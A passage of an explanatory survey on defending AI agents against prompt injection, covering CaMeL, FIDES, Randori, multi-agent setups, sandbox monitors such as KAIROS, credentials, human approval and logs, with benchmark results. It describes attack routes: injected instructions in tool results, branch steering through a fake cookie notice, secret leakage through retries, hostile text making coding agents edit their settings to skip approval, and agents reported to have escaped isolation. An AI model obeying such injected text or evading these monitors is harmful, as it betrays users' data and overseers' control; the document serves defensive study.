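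Suppose an attacker writes in the notes that the assistant should delete the user's files. The program has no step that deletes files, and the model that reads the notes has no tools, so the files are safe. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

The division alone doesn't protect the document. The attacker can replace Bob's address in the notes, or get the second model to return a different one, and the program will follow its planned steps but send the document to the wrong recipient. If CaMeL's policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter uses the address's tag to identify that it came from the notes, and refuses the call or asks the user.

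The policy would block the email even if nobody had tampered with the notes, because the interpreter can't distinguish Bob's real address from a false one when both come from the same file. The user has to confirm the address or have already approved Bob as a contact. Someone also has to write and update the policies.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel. Its attacks place hostile instructions in the results of tool calls. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences using GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so CaMeL's row in the table gives the published figures.

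| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Filter on tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent when there was no attack. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

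The filter in the last row is a model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. It matched CaMeL's security and completed more tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, since such a simple defence could stop them all. AgentDojo's scores can't distinguish a filter that recognises every attack in the test from CaMeL's design, which rules out some kinds of attack however the attacker words them.

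In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two newer models. With the fixed plan but no policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model, because the policies made many tasks impossible.

The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with the policies off, only five of the 622 finished attack runs succeeded. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. The fixed plan therefore provided most of the security in this test, and the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but had significant drawbacks. The policies would probably matter more against an attacker who knew about CaMeL and tried to change an address or an amount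 instead of adding a step.

Two of the five successful attacks got around the fixed plan, both in a task where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file could choose the actions, as it could with an ordinary agent.

### Attacks outside CaMeL's protection

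CaMeL can't help much when the user leaves a decision to untrusted text. If the user asks an assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, an attacker who replaces the file can choose the payee. An attacker can also make the second model write a false summary. The summary can't start a tool call, but the user may believe it.

A plan may also contain choices that depend on what the program finds, such as replying to a message only if it is urgent. An attacker who controls the message can influence that choice, but only among actions already in the plan. Researchers call this branch steering.

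The planning model has to trust some of its input too, including the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could affect the plan. A planted AGENTS.md file could do the same if the developer passed such files to the planning model. CaMeL wouldn't have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, because the server added the hidden recipient after receiving a legitimate call.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak despite CaMeL's tracking. When a secret determines which of two branches a program takes, CaMeL tags only the variables that change on that branch, but a variable that stays the same can also reveal which branch the program took. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. In addition, CaMeL treated untrusted values as trusted once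 a program inserted them into longer text. Better code can fix these faults, but CaMeL's guarantee depends on how well its interpreter enforces it.

### Newer systems

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older technique that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies the technique in a system called FIDES, which has separate labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. The model in FIDES chooses one step at a time rather than writing the whole plan at the start, and the software hides untrusted results from the model by storing them in variables.

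This helps with requests such as completing today's items on a to-do list, where the steps depend on the list's contents. A separate model without tools can read a hidden variable and return an answer in a narrow format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of AgentDojo's attacks. Under enforced policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

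Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a small programming language and gave a computer-checkable proof that its tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. With its policies always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's share. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both in the case where the user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

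Randori completes more tasks partly because its planning model can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable while writing the plan, before seeing any of it. When this ability was removed, the two attacks failed, but the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so a plan might run for an hour before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a simplified representation of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it sends a description to the planning model, which can then add the missing approval.

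Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs made about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of leading models' performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt on the same tasks, the figure was 28%.

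Foerster and colleagues also carried out branch steering by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one, which took it to the attacker's site. Cross-checking the screen with other models didn't reliably prevent this.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Companies increasingly use several agents together, with one assigning work to the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In the paper's example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent had the records summarised and told a messaging agent to send the summary.

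The coordinating agent's planning model never saw the records, but the message it composed for the messaging agent included the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole message, including this untrusted text, as a trusted request from its user. Its planning model read the hostile instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the variables' contents. They tested this design, multi-CaMeL, on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup. All the agents ran without policies, so the table shows only the effect of fixing the plan.

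| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks in this test rarely worked on the newest models even without CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one additional point. A company using a strong model would thus give up a noticeable share of completed tasks for little added protection against these attacks. This could still be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, because a model that resists AgentDojo's fixed attacks may still be deceived by an attacker who keeps adapting.

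### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Few companies have rebuilt their assistants around a special interpreter like CaMeL's, but any developer can check whether an agent combines the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one part prevents the kind of data theft that requires all three, even if the model follows every hostile instruction.

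The rule that Microsoft recommended for build pipelines comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent should not combine untrusted input, access to anything sensitive, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta applies the rule to each session, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

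Meta gives an example of giving up each property:

- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before it books or pays for anything. It may only open web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself.
- A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins.
- A coding agent can change a company's production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts.

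The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but its categories are broad. An agent may read strangers' text and change things as long as it can't reach anything sensitive, and developers may misjudge what is sensitive. Cline's maintainers could have thought of the cache as harmless storage, but the attacker used it to reach the publishing tokens. The coding agent in Meta's example is also exposed if someone takes over a trusted author's account.

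Critics object to the exception for supervised agents. Evoke Security (2025), which sells security services, argues that asking for approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is most useful for finding dangerous combinations, but a developer who finds one still needs controls that work when the model fails.

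### Authorisation in the called service

When a service checks each request itself, an attacker gains no permission by getting the model to agree. The session check that kept customer A from seeing customer B's order is the simplest example. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the established name, complete mediation, for the principle that software should verify every access to a sensitive resource.

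That check didn't help against the hostile support ticket. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out more generally that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A service can partly address this by approving individual requests as well as identifying the caller.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a system that carries out an agent's action only if it matches what was approved. When an agent tries to email an invoice, a gateway records the recipient, the version of the invoice, the user and the session in a fixed format. A policy engine approves that exact record. A separate program, the only one that can send email, checks that the request still matches the approval and that the approval hasn't been used before. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the program doesn't send the email.

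The agent also receives only a short summary of the invoice and a reference number that it can't exchange for the full contents. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%.

Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a coarse policy may still allow the wrong action. For example, if it lets the agent email any invoice to any colleague, a deceived agent can send the wrong invoice. Finer policies prevent more of these errors, but someone has to write a rule for each kind of request and revise it when the work changes.

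### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Some services can't distinguish between tasks and accept any request the credential allows. For these services, the owner can limit the attacker's authority by issuing credentials that cover less and expire sooner. A narrow credential reduces what a deceived agent can do during its task. A short lifetime doesn't limit the agent during the task, but it helps if someone steals the credential and tries to use it later.

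The evidence comes more from incidents than from experiments. Okta's stolen Drift token could not be used because Okta restricted access to approved IP addresses. The longer-lived tokens stolen from Cline and Binance still worked days later.

Narrow credentials take more work to set up because a developer has to find out which permissions a task needs. An agent may also stop when an unexpected problem requires a permission it lacks. Developers often grant broad access instead, as with the service role in the Supabase test. Issuing credentials automatically is more convenient, but the system that issues them needs strong protection, since whoever controls it can create new credentials.

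### Isolating files and the network

Isolation limits how an agent can use its authority to affect other systems. An agent in a container or virtual machine may run hostile code, but the code can reach only the files and network addresses the owner has made available. Unlike a filter on tool calls, isolation also covers scripts the agent writes and runs, and packages it installs.

A strict sandbox may block useful work, because an early step in an attack can look harmless. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a setup guide that tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks legitimately, so a monitor that has to decide immediately must either allow a possible attack or break ordinary setups.

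KAIROS, a monitor outside the agent's virtual machine, can postpone the decision. It puts the hook in a temporary copy of the files while the agent continues working. When the agent records a new version, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the key and, because the attempt reveals what the hook does, discards the hook too. It can also hold some outgoing requests, but not those whose answers the agent needs to continue.

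On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS, about the same as the 82.7% it completed undefended. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse everything its policy didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. The monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation or network request.

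A language model usually decides what to do with the held actions, and an attacker can try to deceive that model too. But the model can approve only actions that the policy leaves undecided. KAIROS also assumes that a hijacked agent won't disguise data to hide its origin. If the agent does, the monitor still controls everything that leaves the virtual machine but may misjudge what to release.

As with GitHub and Hugging Face, lists of approved network destinations have often been too broad. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises reports that Johann Rehberger published that August. ChatGPT and Codex each allowed connections to a cloud provider's domain on which anyone could rent space. Claude Code asked for approval before most commands, but its list of exceptions included network tools that could send data out. An owner can avoid this by approving exact addresses and blocking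 the rest, though the agent then can't look up anything new. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents bypassed their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Settings the agent can't write to

Keeping settings out of an agent's reach stops a hijacked agent from turning off its restrictions or giving itself more permissions. Rehberger found that hostile text could make the coding agent Amp edit its settings file, which could enable new commands and tool servers. GitHub Copilot and Codex had similar weaknesses.

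Making these files read-only for the agent and its subprocesses is less disruptive than the other controls, because most tasks don't require new settings. It is inconvenient when a developer wants the agent to set up a project, because a person then has to make some of the changes.

Deciding which files count as settings is harder. Hooks, build scripts and editor configuration can run commands later, and a coding agent often has a good reason to edit them. Making them read-only would prevent useful work, so an owner might protect the agent's own settings completely and hold changes to the others for review, as KAIROS does.

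### Human approval

A person who must approve the model's actions before they take effect can in principle stop any attack they recognise, including one that no policy anticipated. But they must see the real action. An approval window would have shown postmark-mcp's users an innocent-looking email, and Rehberger's attacks on Copilot changed its settings so that it no longer asked for approval.

Users may not pay much attention even to a genuine request. The CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue, in which people who see constant requests start agreeing to all of them. Willison points out that this can happen to experts, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues add that an attacker can use social engineering to get a confirmation.

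None of them measured how often people approve an agent's requests unread. A better test than the overall approval rate would mix hostile requests into ordinary work and count how many people approve, because most requests are legitimate and even a careful reader would approve those. The closest evidence in the cases above is the CodeBreaker study, in which nine of ten programmers accepted a planted flaw unchanged. They were reviewing code suggestions, so the result doesn't give a rate for approval windows, but it is a reason not to rely on a quick look.

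Approval is likely to work better if requests are rare and the person can judge them. In the example with Bob, the user can check an address much more easily than they can check the program that will use it. CaMeL prompts the user only about calls that its policy can't clear, and KAIROS can show a reviewer what a held file did when it ran. Ma and Schmid tie the user's confirmation to the exact request, so the agent can't get approval for one recipient and then use another. They also let a refused agent save a draft for later, so work can continue while the agent waits for an answer.

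### Logs that allow revocation

Logs that tie each action to a session and a credential, as the Salesforce logs did for the stolen Drift tokens, help the owner revoke the attacker's authority before the next harmful action, though they don't prevent the first one.

The monitor or the called service should keep the log, because the agent's own record may leave out what a script did. A separate log is also harder for a hijacked agent to edit. In KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, every file change and network request has to pass through the monitor, so the monitor can keep a complete record of the agent's outside effects.

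Revocation can fail even when the owner knows about the theft, as it did when Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token, so an owner should test that the stolen credential no longer works.

Detailed logs take up storage and can expose secrets, as Cursor's stolen session records did, so a log should identify a credential without recording its value. Logs also can't undo the leak of a document or reverse most cryptocurrency payments. For such actions, the owner needs a control that applies beforehand, such as a payment limit or a delay during which someone can cancel.
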